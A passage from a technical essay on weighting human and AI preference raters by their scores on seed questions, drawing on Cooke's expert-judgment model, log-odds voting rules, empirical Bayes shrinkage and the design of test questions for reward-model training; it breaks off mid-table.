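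Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani avoided the bias by using every possible division of the seed questions, and performance weights won in 45 of their 62 datasets. Some of those datasets were parts of the same large study. Colson and Cooke removed these and any overlaps with their own 33 studies, which left 31 wins in 40. The same calculation on their own data gave 23 wins in 33, for a total of 54 in 73, and a difference this large is very unlikely to be chance. These totals are the best evidence that performance weights do better on the combined score, but because that score favors narrow ranges, the totals do too.

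Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe objected more broadly in 2015 that unequal weights were unlikely to bring significant benefits, because it is hard to build a reliable and valid measure of expertise. Cooke pointed out in a reply, *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015), that they had not used the extensive public data on experts' performance. Bolger and Rowe answered in *There is Data, and then there is Data* (2015) that only experimental evidence could settle the matter.

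The public data answer part of the objection, since scores on some seed questions help to predict scores on others. They provide much less evidence about whether the scores carry over to the target questions, which may be harder or concern events further in the future. Cooke and colleagues accept that the results might not extend to the targets if the differences between experts came from something specific to the seed questions. The organisers of a few studies later learned the target answers, but there are too few such studies to settle the dispute.

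### Whether experts differ by more than chance

Performance weighting makes sense only if the scores reflect lasting differences between the experts. *Are Performance Weights Beneficial?* (Marti, Mazzuchi and Cooke, 2021) tests the alternative, called the random expert hypothesis, which holds that differences in score come from chance, such as an expert being tired that day or an unlucky choice of questions.

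The test shuffles the answers within a panel. For each seed question, a computer randomly assigns each real expert's answer to a different imaginary expert. Each imaginary expert then has one answer to every question, taken from a mix of real experts. If the hypothesis is true, the real panel's scores should look like a shuffled panel's.

Cooke and colleagues tested the hypothesis that experts' scores differ only by chance. They shuffled the answers among the experts in each of 49 panels 1,000 times. If the hypothesis were true, the real panel's average calibration score should beat 95% of the shuffled ones in two or three studies. It did so in 20. Shuffling was especially poor at reproducing the very low scores of the worst real experts. They reject the hypothesis overall but estimate that it may hold in about a fifth of the studies.

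They also argue that rejecting it defeats the assumption that equal weights are at least as good. This doesn't follow, because experts can differ in skill while a short test still ranks them badly, and then equal weights may do better than weights that are mostly noise. In Cooke's example, an expert whose 90% ranges catch only 60% of the true values has a 14% chance of scoring higher than a perfectly calibrated expert on ten seed questions, and a 24% chance on five. Smaller differences in skill would be even harder to detect. Economists call a similar effect the forecast combination puzzle. A simple average of forecasts often beats an average with theoretically optimal weights, because errors in estimating the weights cancel the benefit.

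A later retest had more mixed results. In *Is every expert equal?*, a bachelor's thesis with Cooke on its committee, Harkema (2022) compared the best expert in each of 50 real panels with the best in shuffled panels. Harkema could reject the random expert hypothesis for the studies as a whole, but not for the health studies or the policy studies alone. Those groups are smaller, so the test may have missed a difference. Harkema also suggests that the weights may work mainly by reducing the influence of poor experts. If so, dropping the worst performers and weighting the rest equally might provide much of the benefit.

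Cooke wrote or co-wrote most of the favourable analyses, and nearly all of the evidence comes from the archive of studies that used Cooke's method. The archive is public, and critics do check the calculations. But experiments by other groups on new questions would be more informative than further analysis of the same answers.

### Credentials, citations and peer ratings

The evidence suggests that reputation is a poor predictor of performance, so organisers probably can't replace seed questions by giving more weight to senior or respected experts. In *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*, Hemming, Hanea and colleagues used answers from 58 people to 13 questions about future events on the Great Barrier Reef, such as how much coral bleaching the next survey of a particular reef would find. Some individuals did better than their group's average, but nobody could have picked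 them out in advance by their credentials or demographic details. Hemming and colleagues note that other research has found the same for age, experience and peer recommendations.

Hemming and colleagues then applied Cooke's weights to the same data. The weights could improve the group's judgments but were not guaranteed to. They think seed questions are mainly useful for checking which combination works best, even if that turns out to be equal weights.

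Researchers have also proposed weights based on how often experts cite one another. Cooke warned that these are harder to calculate than they look, and that counting citations from outside the panel would take much more work. Citations also measure how useful other researchers find someone's publications, but the panel needs people who know how uncertain their own estimates are, and a leading scientist may be poor at that. About three-quarters of the 530 experts in Cooke and colleagues' data had calibration scores below 0.05, although all of them had been vetted in some way.

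### Panels of language models

Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, tried seed-question weights on panels of language models. The models answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers many academic and professional subjects, and from MMLU-Pro, a harder version with up to ten options per question. The experiment used the weights to combine the models' answers, not to train any model, and it involved no human raters.

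Each model gave a probability for every option. Zheng and Zhang used 20% of the questions in each subject as seed questions and the rest as targets, and averaged the results over five random splits. For each subject, they weighted each model in proportion to the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the right answers on the seed questions, which is the exponential of its average log score. A model that typically gives the right answer a probability of 60% therefore gets twice the weight of one that typically gives it 30%.

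The method Zheng and Zhang call "Cooke weighting" leaves out both the calibration test and the information score. It also adds up scores for individual questions, which Cooke has long advised against.

They tested a panel of three leading commercial models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.4) and a mixed panel that added four others, most of them weaker. The table shows the percentage of target questions that each approach got right.

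| Panel and test | Weakest model | Best model | Equal averaging | Seed-question weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three models, MMLU | 85.3 | 93.8 | 93.9 | 94.0 |
| Three models, MMLU-Pro | 73.6 | 87.8 | 86.0 | 88.0 |
| Seven models, MMLU | 73.6 | 93.6 | 92.1 | 94.3 |
| Seven models, MMLU-Pro | 61.9 | 87.97 | 83.8 | 87.8 |

Weighting helped most where the models differed most in accuracy. On MMLU, two of the three commercial models were almost equally accurate and could together outweigh the third, so weighting added only 0.2 percentage points. Zheng and Zhang describe this panel as homogeneous, but its members were up to 14 points apart on MMLU-Pro, where weighting added 2 points. In the mixed panel, whose best and worst models were 26 points apart on MMLU-Pro, weighting added 4 points.

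Even so, the weighted panel of seven did no better on MMLU-Pro than its best member, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored 87.97% alone compared with the panel's 87.78%. The difference is within the variation between splits. The weights there mostly undid the harm from averaging in weaker models. Someone with the seed scores could have picked the best model and saved the cost of running the other six.

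The weighted panel gave a wrong answer with more than 70% confidence on 1.8% of the questions, compared with 3.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The rate was also 1.8% with equal weights, so the improvement came from combining the models, not from weighting them.

A judge's skill can also vary by subject. In another experiment, Zheng and Zhang combined the three commercial models with five simulated ones that were reliable in general but confidently wrong about economics. Equal averaging got 67% of the economics questions right. Giving each model one weight for all subjects raised this to 85%, and giving it a separate weight for each subject raised it to 89%. The single weight did worse than separate weights because the simulated models' good answers in other subjects partly offset their failures in economics.

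For raters, as for experts and models, weights can help only if the differences in skill are large enough to detect with the seed questions. A developer could check this with the shuffling test. If raters have all answered the same seed questions, their real scores should be more spread out than the scores of imaginary raters made from shuffled answers. If the real scores are not more spread out, the developer has no reason from the seed questions to trust one rater over another, and unequal weights would mostly reflect luck.

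## Turning a rater's score into a weight on preference labels

Suppose a developer has tested its raters on seed questions with known correct answers, and the differences between raters are too large to be luck. One rater picked the better answer on 90% of the questions, and two others did so on 60%. The developer still has to decide how much more the 90% rater's labels should count and where in the training calculation to apply the weight.

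### What a stated probability adds

A rater's choices alone can show how accurate the rater is, but not how well calibrated. If raters also state how sure they are, the developer can give them a Brier or logarithmic score, where lower is better. The three raters below all pick the better answer 80% of the time.

| Stated probability of being right | Actual accuracy | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
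| Always 80% | 80% | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| Always 99% | 80% | 0.20 | 0.93 |
| 95% on half the questions, 65% on the rest | 95% and 65% | 0.14 | 0.42 |

To do this, the organisers need only one right answer per question, not a known probability. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) uses the same property to train AI judges. Because both scores are strictly proper, a judge trained on one label per pair still learns, on average, the true share of people who prefer each answer.

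Stated probabilities also let the weight vary from label to label. The developer can use the seed questions to correct each rater's overconfidence, then give more weight to the labels a rater is surer of. For the rater who always says 99%, the correction lowers every probability to 80%. The rater who says 95% and 65% needs no correction, and the rule described below gives this rater's 95% labels nearly five times the weight of the 65% labels.

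Some evidence suggests that confidence is useful in this way, but it comes from a language model's confidence. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a small model labelled Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and a larger model learned from the labels. The larger model reached 67.7% accuracy when trained on the 30% of labels the small model was most confident about, compared with 65.9% when trained on all the small model's labels and 64.4% when trained on the human ones.

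### The log-odds rule

For raters who only choose, the standard rule comes from a short calculation. Assume that A and B are equally likely to be the better answer before anyone votes, that raters make their mistakes independently, and that rater k is right with probability p_k whichever answer is better. If A is better, this rater votes for A with probability p_k. If B is better, the rater votes for A with probability 1 − p_k. A vote for A therefore multiplies the odds in favour of A by p_k / (1 − p_k), and a vote for B divides them by the same number. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum in which each vote has the weight

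w_k = ln(p_k / (1 − p_k)).

Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush published this rule in 1982. It gives a weight of 0 to a rater who is right half the time, 0.41 at 60%, 1.10 at 75%, 2.20 at 90% and 4.60 at 99%.

Suppose the 90% rater votes for A and both 60% raters vote for B. The total weight is 2.20 for A and 0.81 for B, so A wins. The odds that A is the better answer are 9 / (1.5 × 1.5) = 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%. Six 60% raters would be needed to outvote the 90% rater.

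With this panel, the log-odds rule always follows the 90% rater and is right 90% of the time, compared with 79% for a simple majority vote. Weighting votes in proportion to accuracy would not help, because the two weaker raters together would still outweigh the 90% rater, 1.2 to 0.9.

A rater who scores below 50% gets a negative weight, which reverses their votes. Li (2026) points out in *Calibrate, Don't Curate* that a judge who is right 30% of the time is as informative, once the votes are reversed, as one who is right 70% of the time. With people, it would be better to find out first why they score so low. For example, one of Anthropic's datasets asked for the more harmful reply, and a rater who missed that instruction would score far below chance until someone explained it.

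### When raters make the same mistakes

The log-odds rule counts every vote as separate evidence, which is wrong if raters share mistakes. Suppose six 60% raters vote for B against the 90% rater. If their errors are independent, B is the better answer with 56% probability. Now suppose that on one comparison in ten, all six make the same judgment for the same reason, such as a convincing link that none of them clicks. Each is still right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent on the other comparisons. Their unanimous vote is now much weaker evidence, and the probability that B is better falls to 21%. The rule would still pick B, because shared mistakes can't be detected from accuracy scores alone.

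Li tested the rule on 38 AI judges and 350 pairs of answers from JudgeBench, a set of comparisons with objectively correct answers. In each of 100 random splits, half the pairs served as seed questions and the other half as the test. Log-odds weights raised accuracy from 70.4% with a majority vote to 73.9%, but the average log score worsened from 0.568 to 1.231. That is worse than the 0.693 earned by giving every answer a 50% chance. Shared mistakes are a likely reason, since many of the judges came from the same few families of models, and Li notes that such judges' errors are correlated.

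Using only the three judges with the best seed scores gave 80.3% accuracy and a log score of 0.501. Li nevertheless recommends keeping all the judges and correcting the combined probability afterwards, which reportedly lowered the log score to 0.016. That figure is hard to reconcile with the accuracy, since it means the correct answer typically received a probability of 98%. The uncorrected results are a better guide, and they support dropping weak judges when there are many of them and they tend to agree.

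Developers can reduce the problem by testing the combined vote on more seed questions and shrinking its log-odds until the stated probabilities match how often the vote is right. This cannot change which answer wins. To change the winner, developers have to find which raters make the same mistakes and treat them more like one rater.

### Three places to put the weight

If several raters judge each pair, the developer can use the weights to combine their judgments into one label before training. Training can then use the winning answer as an ordinary label, or keep the probability that each answer is better. With the second option, if A is better with 80% probability, the loss is 0.8 times the loss for a label of A plus 0.2 times the loss for a label of B.

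When only one rater labels each pair, a developer can't check that label against other raters' labels. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) proves a limit on how well reversed labels can be detected in this case. If a label is as likely to be reversed as not, and the developer knows the true score difference d between the answers, the best possible guess about whether the label is reversed is wrong with probability 1 / (1 + e^|d|), which is 27% for a difference of 1. Identifying every reversed label among 100,000 would require differences of more than about 11.5.

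One way round this is to count the model being trained as another vote. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) combines a rater's reliability with the probability that the model gives to the rater's choice, which amounts to adding the two log-odds. If the model gives a choice only a 30% probability, the combined probability that the choice is right is 79% for a rater who is right 90% of the time and 39% for one who is right 60% of the time. Training would then mostly follow the first rater's label and mostly reverse the second's. But the model learned from the same raters, so its vote is not independent either.

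The developer can instead multiply each label's loss by its rater's weight, which works even if each pair has only one rater. Ghafouri and colleagues list several ways to turn a score into a weight, including an all-or-nothing cut-off, a straight line and an S-shaped curve. They intend these for consistency scores, but the same methods apply to seed scores. The log-odds rule is another option, although its proof covers combining votes and does not show that it is the best multiplier for a loss.

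**A rater temperature.** The developer can also put the number inside the formula that links scores to choices:

P(rater k prefers A to B) = sigmoid(b_k(r(A) − r(B))).

A rater with b = 0 picks at random, and one with a high b nearly always picks the higher-scoring answer. The method also works when only one rater labels each pair. We can calculate b directly from a rater's seed score. If the answers in seed comparisons typically differ in score by D, a rater who is right with probability p has b = ln(p / (1 − p)) / D, so b is proportional to the rater's log-odds weight. Setting b to 1 for the 90% rater gives 0.18 for each 60% rater.

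These choices lead to different reward models. Suppose A is the better answer in 100 comparisons that are about as hard as the seed questions, and all three raters label every comparison. On average, the first rater chooses A 90 times and the other two choose it 60 times each.

| Treatment of the labels | Needs several raters per pair? | Learned score difference |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight for every label | No | 0.85 |
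| Majority vote | Yes | 1.34 |
| Log-odds vote | Yes | 2.20 |
| Log-odds multiplier on the loss | No | 1.51 |
| Rater temperature | No | 2.20 |

The log-odds vote gives 2.20 because it follows the 90% rater every time. Using the vote's probabilities instead of its winning answers would give 1.55. The temperature also gives 2.20, because a difference of that size exactly predicts how often each rater chose A, 90% for the better rater and 60% for the other two. With a multiplier, the weaker raters' votes for B still count as evidence that the two answers are close in quality.

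Multipliers and temperatures differ most when raters work on different subjects. Suppose the 90% rater labels only medical answers and the 60% raters label only cooking answers. A multiplier cannot correct the scores in either subject, because everyone who labels a subject has the same weight. The reward model learns a difference of 2.20 between good and bad medical answers but only 0.41 between good and bad recipes. Training will then push the language model less to improve its recipes, just because less reliable people judged them. With temperatures, the difference is 2.20 in both subjects.

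That correction depends on the assumption that raters make most of their mistakes on close comparisons. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, present the temperature formula alongside an older one, in which a rater reports the opposite of the intended choice at a fixed rate, however obvious the better answer is. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) also describes a rater in two ways, either as having a temperature between 0 and 1 or as switching between careful work and random labelling. A fixed error rate suits someone who clicks without reading, while a temperature suits someone who reads carefully but cannot spot small differences. Seed questions can show which description fits if some are easy and some are hard.

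In the example, if the developer attributes all the raters' errors to a fixed rate of slips, every vote for B counts as a slip, and the learned score difference grows without limit.

Developers can also learn temperatures during training, without seed questions. Hosseini and colleagues did this with simulated raters who never labelled the same pair. When three of four raters were reliable and one systematically chose the worse option, their method learned the right ranking in all 200 runs. With three such adversaries and one reliable rater, it learned the reverse ranking every time. Developers can avoid this problem with seed questions, which show which raters are right without relying on the majority.

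*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a 2024 workshop paper on language models, adjusts the Bradley–Terry formula for how closely a rater's choices are likely to match what the rater really values. In a test where raters were likely to misjudge answers, the adjusted models gave more weight to factual accuracy than models from existing methods did.

### The price of unequal weights

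Unequal weights make the result depend on fewer labels. The usual measure is the effective sample size,

(Σw)² / Σw².

The effective sample size of a set of weighted labels is the number of equally weighted labels whose average would have the same variance. If n labels are equally noisy, the variance of their plain average is proportional to 1/n, and that of their weighted average to Σw² / (Σw)², so the effective sample size is (Σw)² / Σw². Three labels with weights of 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41 have an effective sample size of about 1.75.

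Suppose 10,000 of a developer's 100,000 labels come from raters who scored 90% and the rest from raters who scored 60%. Log-odds weights reduce the effective sample size to about 54,000. If the seed scores were misleading and all the raters were equally good, the weighting would waste the equivalent of nearly half the data. If the scores are right, the weighted labels would identify the better answer on comparisons of the same kind as reliably as about 260,000 equally weighted labels from the same mix of raters.

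The number of raters matters as well as the number of labels, because one person's habits affect all of that person's labels. A developer can calculate the effective number of raters by applying the same formula to each rater's total weight. In Anthropic's project, about 20 people supplied about 80% of the data, so even if every label counted equally, the effective number of raters was at most about 31. Giving most of the weight to the best few would lower that number further and give their quirks more influence on the model.

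### Shrinking noisy scores

The log-odds rule works poorly on short tests. A rater who gets ten out of ten gets an infinite weight, because their observed accuracy is 100%. Li addresses this by adding one right answer and one wrong answer to every rater's record, which lowers the weight to ln(11/1), or 2.40. A rater with one right answer out of one gets only ln(2/1), or 0.69.

This pulls every rater toward 50%, although most pools of raters do better than that. It makes more sense to pull each rater toward the pool's average, and by more when the rater has answered fewer questions. PEBS, Raj's method for correcting how generously people score, uses the standard formula for this:

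shrunk estimate = ω × (rater's own estimate) + (1 − ω) × (pool average), where ω = τ² / (τ² + V).

Here V is the variance that comes from testing the rater on a limited number of questions, and τ² is the variance of true ability between raters. To estimate τ², the analyst takes the variance of the raters' observed scores and subtracts the average V. This method is called empirical Bayes because it estimates how much to shrink from the data.

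Suppose the pool's average accuracy is 75%, raters' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, and one rater gets 19 of 20 seed questions right. Then V is 0.75 × 0.25 / 20, or 0.0094, τ² is 0.0064, and ω is 0.41. The estimate of the rater's accuracy falls from 95% to 83%, and the log-odds weight falls from 2.94 to 1.59. With 95 of 100 right, the estimate would be 90% and the weight 2.25. If the raters' scores vary no more than chance would produce, τ² is zero and everyone gets the same weight.

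Raj's PRISM experiment shows how much shrinkage can matter, though it concerned rating scales rather than skill. The table gives the root-mean-square error in predicting people's held-out ratings, with and without shrinkage.

| Conversion from reward to rating | Error, in points |
|---|---|
| None | 27.13 |
| The same slope and offset for everyone | 25.52 |
| A separate slope and offset for each person | 23.73 |
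| A separate slope and offset, shrunk toward the average | 23.33 |

Correcting for each person separately produced most of the improvement. Shrinkage added a little more, and helped most for people with few ratings. Without shrinkage, a personal correction needed about 20 ratings per person to match the common one, but with shrinkage it did better with only five. At around three ratings, even the personal correction with shrinkage did worse than the common one.

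The method also reduced the error by 9.7% on PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of how harmful prompts are. But it failed badly in some other tests. When Raj trained reward models to predict an answer's coherence and grouped the ratings by prompt instead of by person, the correction more than doubled the error for two of the four underlying language models.

Shrinkage can hurt unusual raters. On PRISM, it helped about 72% of people and hurt 28%. A rater who really is far from the average is hard to distinguish from an unlucky one when both have given few ratings, so the formula pulls both toward the average. If seed scores are shrunk this way, an outstanding new rater will have too little influence until they have answered more questions.

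### Skill that varies by subject

*The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022) is an early study of preference training with raters whose skill varies by subject. Daniels-Koch and Freedman replaced the fixed temperature with one that depends on the comparison. They simulated four raters, each specialising in a different range of a simulated robot's behaviour, and assigned each comparison either to a random rater or to the one with the most expertise in it.

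Picking the expert raised the final reward from 259 to 890 on a walking task and from 396 to 756 on balancing a pole. Each figure is an average of five runs, and the pole results varied so much that the gain on that task is less certain. The experiment also gave the algorithm perfect knowledge of each rater's expertise, so it shows the benefit of having that knowledge without testing a way to get it. Daniels-Koch and Freedman write that their first attempts to estimate expertise suggested it would be hard.

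Some comparisons also fell outside every rater's speciality, so choosing a rater could not fix them. Asking for comparisons between similar behaviours made such cases rarer. This approach helped slightly on the walking task but hurt on the pole task, possibly because the behaviours were then too alike for the comparison to be informative.

Liu and colleagues describe later methods that choose the rater as well as the question. Some assume the developer knows each rater's temperature, and others try to infer it. One method from 2026 lets temperature vary with the type of conversation and picks conversations and raters together, to get as much information about the reward model as possible from each label. For two nearly equal answers, the information in a label is proportional to b², so one label from the 90% rater gives about as much information as 29 from a 60% rater. When one answer is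 far better, a very consistent rater is less useful, because they will choose the better answer every time and the developer cannot tell from their labels how much better it is.

Choosing raters in advance is more efficient than weighting them afterwards, because the developer doesn't pay for labels that then get little weight. But it requires seed scores before the main work starts, and scoring raters by subject takes many more questions. Twenty seed questions spread over four subjects leave five for each. If skill in a subject varies between raters as much as in the earlier example, ω for a five-question score is only 0.15, so the estimate would be mostly the pool's average. A better fallback is the rater's own average over all subjects, which uses all 20 answers.

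### The missing trial

No published trial appears to have scored human preference raters on seed questions, trained a language model on labels weighted by their scores, and compared it with one trained on equal weights. A developer may have run one privately. Researchers who test raters on known answers tend to use the results to exclude data. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), for instance, discarded 151 of 972 judgments because of incomplete answer pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour, and counted the rest.

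Several studies each cover part of what is needed. Li scored judges on known answers and weighted their votes, but the judges were AI models and Li did not train anything on the results. Driss and colleagues trained reward models on weighted human labels but did not score the raters. *Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment and Sample Weighting for Knowledge-Based Misinformation Detection* (2024) weighted people's labels by their reliability and improved a classifier's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, by up to 0.041. Those labels were about misinformation, where there is usually a fact to check.

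The closest work on training is by Cao and colleagues, who used MultiPref, a dataset with labels from 227 people, and estimated each person's reliability during training, without seed questions. An AI judge then compared the trained models' answers with reference answers. After correcting for length, Llama-3-8B won 41.1% of comparisons, up from 36.7% with ordinary DPO, and Mistral-7B won 31.8%, up from 28.8%.

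It is unclear how much of this gain came from telling good raters from bad. Cao and colleagues also ran their method on data that didn't record who gave each label, treating all the labels as one rater's. The gains were about as large, at 3.3 points for Llama and 7.0 for Mistral. The method can therefore achieve gains of this size just by discounting individual labels to which the model assigns low probability.

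Seed questions may be especially useful for preference labels because reliability is hard to infer from two-way choices alone. *REALM* (2026) estimates one reliability value per annotator without known answers. It ranked simulated annotators correctly in every test, but on a two-choice task it gave 0.28 to an annotator whose true value was 0.9. A weight based on that estimate would greatly reduce a good rater's influence.

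A convincing trial would compare the weighted model with an unweighted one and with a model trained with the same weights randomly reassigned to different raters. Reassigning the weights would keep their spread but remove their link to skill. If the weighted model did no better than the shuffled one, the seed scores would have added nothing. The trial should also compare weighting with dropping the worst raters, which is simpler and, in Li's uncorrected results, did better than weighting everyone.

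## Designing the seed questions

Performance weights depend on how raters answer the seed questions, so flaws in the questions carry over to the weights. Seed questions for preference labels need to have known answers, resemble the raters' ordinary work, vary in difficulty, cover the subjects raters will judge, and be hard to tell apart from the other items.

### Clear answers and hard questions

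Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, show why the answer has to be clear. In their model, a rater reads a comparison carefully with probability η and otherwise flips a coin. An expert labels the same comparison, and the company records whether the two agree. If a share p of careful raters would choose A, and the expert chooses A with probability q, the chance of agreement is

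1/2 + 2η(p − 1/2)(q − 1/2).

When p and q are both 0.6, a fully careful rater agrees with the expert 52% of the time and a coin-flipper 50%, so the check barely distinguishes them. When both are 0.95, the careful rater agrees 90.5% of the time. Estimating η with the same precision takes about 400 times as many comparisons in the first case as in the second.

Many ordinary comparisons are close calls, so it takes many of them to tell careful work from somewhat careless work. On three of the four preference datasets that Liu, Wang and colleagues examined, an inspector checking randomly chosen labels would need 100 to 500 per rater, even with perfect knowledge of how people's preferences divide. If each rater produces 1,000 labels a week, the inspector would have to check 10 to 50 percent of a week's labels, which may be too many to be practical.

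Their follow-up, *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, finds clearer questions by selecting the answer pairs for which a reward model predicts people's preference with the most confidence. On most of the six preference datasets, the recorded labels matched the model's predictions for over 90% of the pairs in the top tenth by confidence. The method takes little effort, but human experts should check the candidates afterwards, because a reward model's confident predictions can also reflect a mistake it learned from its raters, such as a preference for longer answers.

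Questions with very clear answers tend to be easy, so they reveal little about skill. Suppose two raters make most of their mistakes on close comparisons, and their rater temperatures are 1 and 0.5. The table shows how often each is right at three levels of difficulty. The last column gives the number of seed questions needed for the expected gap between their scores to be twice its standard error.

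| Score difference between the two answers | Better rater | Weaker rater | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 52% | 3,200 |
| 2 | 88% | 73% | 54 |
| 9.2 | 99.99% | 99% | 410 |

The last row is about as easy as the seed questions in the follow-up's experiment, where a reward model gave the better answer a probability above 99.99%.

Easy questions are much better at catching carelessness. Someone who clicks at random on a fifth of the items will get only about 90% of the easiest questions right, while a careful rater will get nearly all of them right. About 36 questions would be enough to tell the two apart. A developer that only wants to drop careless raters can therefore use easy questions. To weight raters by skill, it needs questions that raters often get wrong but that specialists agree on when they have enough time.

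The right answers to the seed questions should also vary. *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (2026) describes a project in which native speakers judged whether texts conflicted with widely held values. Every batch of 50 texts contained 10 clear-cut ones, and the work in each language passed if the speakers called more than 95% of these inappropriate. But "inappropriate" was the expected answer for all ten, so a person who gave that answer to every text would pass. In preference comparisons, organisers can avoid this problem by putting the better answer first half the time and making it the shorter one about as often as the longer one. They should also watch for questions about one country's laws or idioms, which favour people from that country.

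### Likeness and concealment

Rules on looking things up differ between projects. The values project allowed search engines but not language models. In *A Good Talk Does not Look Like a Summary, It Teaches You!* (2026), annotators who judged videos explaining research papers were told to answer the test questions from their own knowledge. For weighting, the test should follow the same rules as the real work. If raters may search when they compare ordinary answers, a closed-book test will underrate people who are good at checking. Raters must not be able to find the answer key, so questions copied from a public benchmark are a poor choice.

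Many projects use attention checks instead of real seed questions. In *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), participants labelled social media posts in sets of 30, and three items in each set told them which label to choose. The researchers excluded the work of anyone who failed two of the three. These checks catch people who aren't reading, but not people who read carefully and judge badly.

The golden-questions follow-up compared the two approaches on the recruitment site Prolific. Ninety raters each chose the safer of two answers in nine comparisons, two of which were test items. For half the raters, the test items were ordinary-looking pairs in which one answer was very clearly safer. For the rest, the same pairs came with an instruction such as "please select Response 1". Raters knew they would earn a bonus, worth half their base pay, only if they got the test items right.

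| Type of test item | Accuracy on the other seven, both test items right | Accuracy on the other seven, at least one wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking pair | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Pair with an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The gap was 11 points for the ordinary-looking pairs and 7 for the instructed ones, and the researchers conclude that realistic questions are better at picking out good raters. That is plausible, but the experiment is too small to show it. Each half produced only 315 answers to the other questions, so each gap has a standard error of about 4 points, and the 4-point difference between the gaps has a standard error of at least 5. The 11-point gap is harder to explain by chance.

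Seed questions can also be openly identified as tests. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* studies this approach on tasks such as marking objects in images, where workers can choose to do a quick job or a thorough one. Testing workers both before the job and regularly during it kept quality higher than doing either alone, and adding warnings or bonuses helped further. Visible tests are useful for teaching people and keeping them careful, but a poor basis for weights, because people can try harder when they know someone is scoring them.

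*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduces a preference dataset called Community Alignment. Attention tests made up 9.4% of the tasks in the training phase, and raters had to explain their choice in writing for 28% of labels during the main collection. The organisers mostly responded to poor work with more guidance, but they removed over 350 people who failed several checks. Written reasons are useful where no answer key exists, although someone has to read them.

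### How many questions

A rater who gets 15 of 20 seed questions right has an estimated accuracy of 75%. The standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 20), or about 10 percentage points, which gives a 95% range of roughly 56% to 94%. The rater's log-odds weight could therefore range from about 0.2 to 2.8. With 75 right out of 100, the standard error is about 4 points, and the weight is between about 0.7 and 1.6.

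Short tests can also rank people wrongly. A rater whose true accuracy is 70% will outscore one whose true accuracy is 80% about 18% of the time on a 20-question test, and about 4% of the time on a 100-question test. Shrinking each score toward the pool's average reduces the effect of these errors. If true accuracies in the pool have a standard deviation of 8 points, a rater's own score counts for as much as the pool's average after about 29 questions.

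The golden-questions follow-up recommends between a few tens of questions and a hundred. For someone who labels 1,000 pairs a week, a hundred questions is a tenth of one week's work. Expert panels use far fewer, with a median of 10 seed questions and a maximum of 21 in the 45 studies that Calleo analyses, though each answer contains three or five quantiles and so carries more information than a choice between A and B. At that scale, more questions don't reliably make the result more stable. De Nooy (2025), in *Cooke's Classical Model*, removed individual seed questions from 49 studies. Some weighting schemes were more stable in studies with more questions, while others showed no clear trend.

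Zheng and Zhang tested how the number of seed questions affects subject-by-subject weights, using their panel of seven language models and the harder multiple-choice test.

| Weights | Accuracy with 5 seed questions per subject | Accuracy with 50 |
|---|---|---|
| A separate weight for each subject | 85.85% | 87.42% |
| One weight for all subjects | 86.52% | 86.78% |

With only five questions per subject, separate weights did worse than a single weight. With more questions they did better, but by less than one point. Human raters would probably need more than fifty questions per subject, because the models gave a probability for every option, which reveals more about each judge than a single choice. The models also differed more in accuracy than a screened pool of raters might.

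Covering every subject still matters, because a single weight can give a specialist too little influence. Zheng and Zhang added simulated models that were excellent in one subject and unreliable elsewhere. On business questions, equal averaging got 97.9% right and separate weights for each subject got 100%, but a single weight got only 88.4% because the business specialists' poor answers in other subjects lowered their weight.

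### Questions that stand or fall together

These calculations assume that each question provides independent evidence. Suppose 20 seed questions come from four long documents, five from each, and the correlation between a rater's results on questions about the same document is 0.3. Survey statisticians call the resulting loss of precision the design effect. For equal groups of m questions with correlation ρ, it is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, or 2.2 here. The 20 questions therefore provide about as much evidence as nine independent ones, and the standard error rises from 10 points to 14.

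Calleo works out the equivalent correction for Cooke's calibration score. Seed questions in expert studies often ask for the same quantity in several regions or years. If an unexpected event pushes all the true values up together, they fall in the upper intervals of every expert's answers, and a well-calibrated expert looks badly calibrated. In Calleo's simulations with fairly strong dependence, about 5% of perfectly calibrated experts should have scored below 0.05, but 10% did on 10 questions and 62% did on 100. Adding related questions made the error worse because the score counted each one as new evidence. If every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, no number of them is worth more than about 15 independent ones.

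One of the real studies concerned political violence. Its 21 seed questions included the number of terrorist attacks in 2016 in each of eight world regions. Calleo estimates that the 21 questions were equivalent to about 11 independent ones, or 8 to 15 depending on how the analyst models the dependence. All 15 experts who answered every question had ordinary calibration scores below 0.001, and one of them received 98% of the weight. The correction raised everyone's score and moved 13% of the total weight from that expert to two others, but the panel still looked poorly calibrated.

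The corrected scores measure the evidence more accurately, but they do not give better forecasts. In the simulations with the strongest dependence, uncorrected weights cut forecasting error by about 17% compared with equal weights, and corrected weights by about 14%. Calleo explains that an uncorrected score is too harsh on everyone but still penalises bad experts most. Organisers should therefore correct for dependence when they use a score to decide whether someone is competent, but have less reason to when they only want a better average.

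### Where the questions can come from

Organisers of AI feedback have several possible sources of seed questions, and each tests something different.

| Source | Example | What a high score shows |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable facts | Two replies give different years for the same treaty | Knowledge, or willingness to check |
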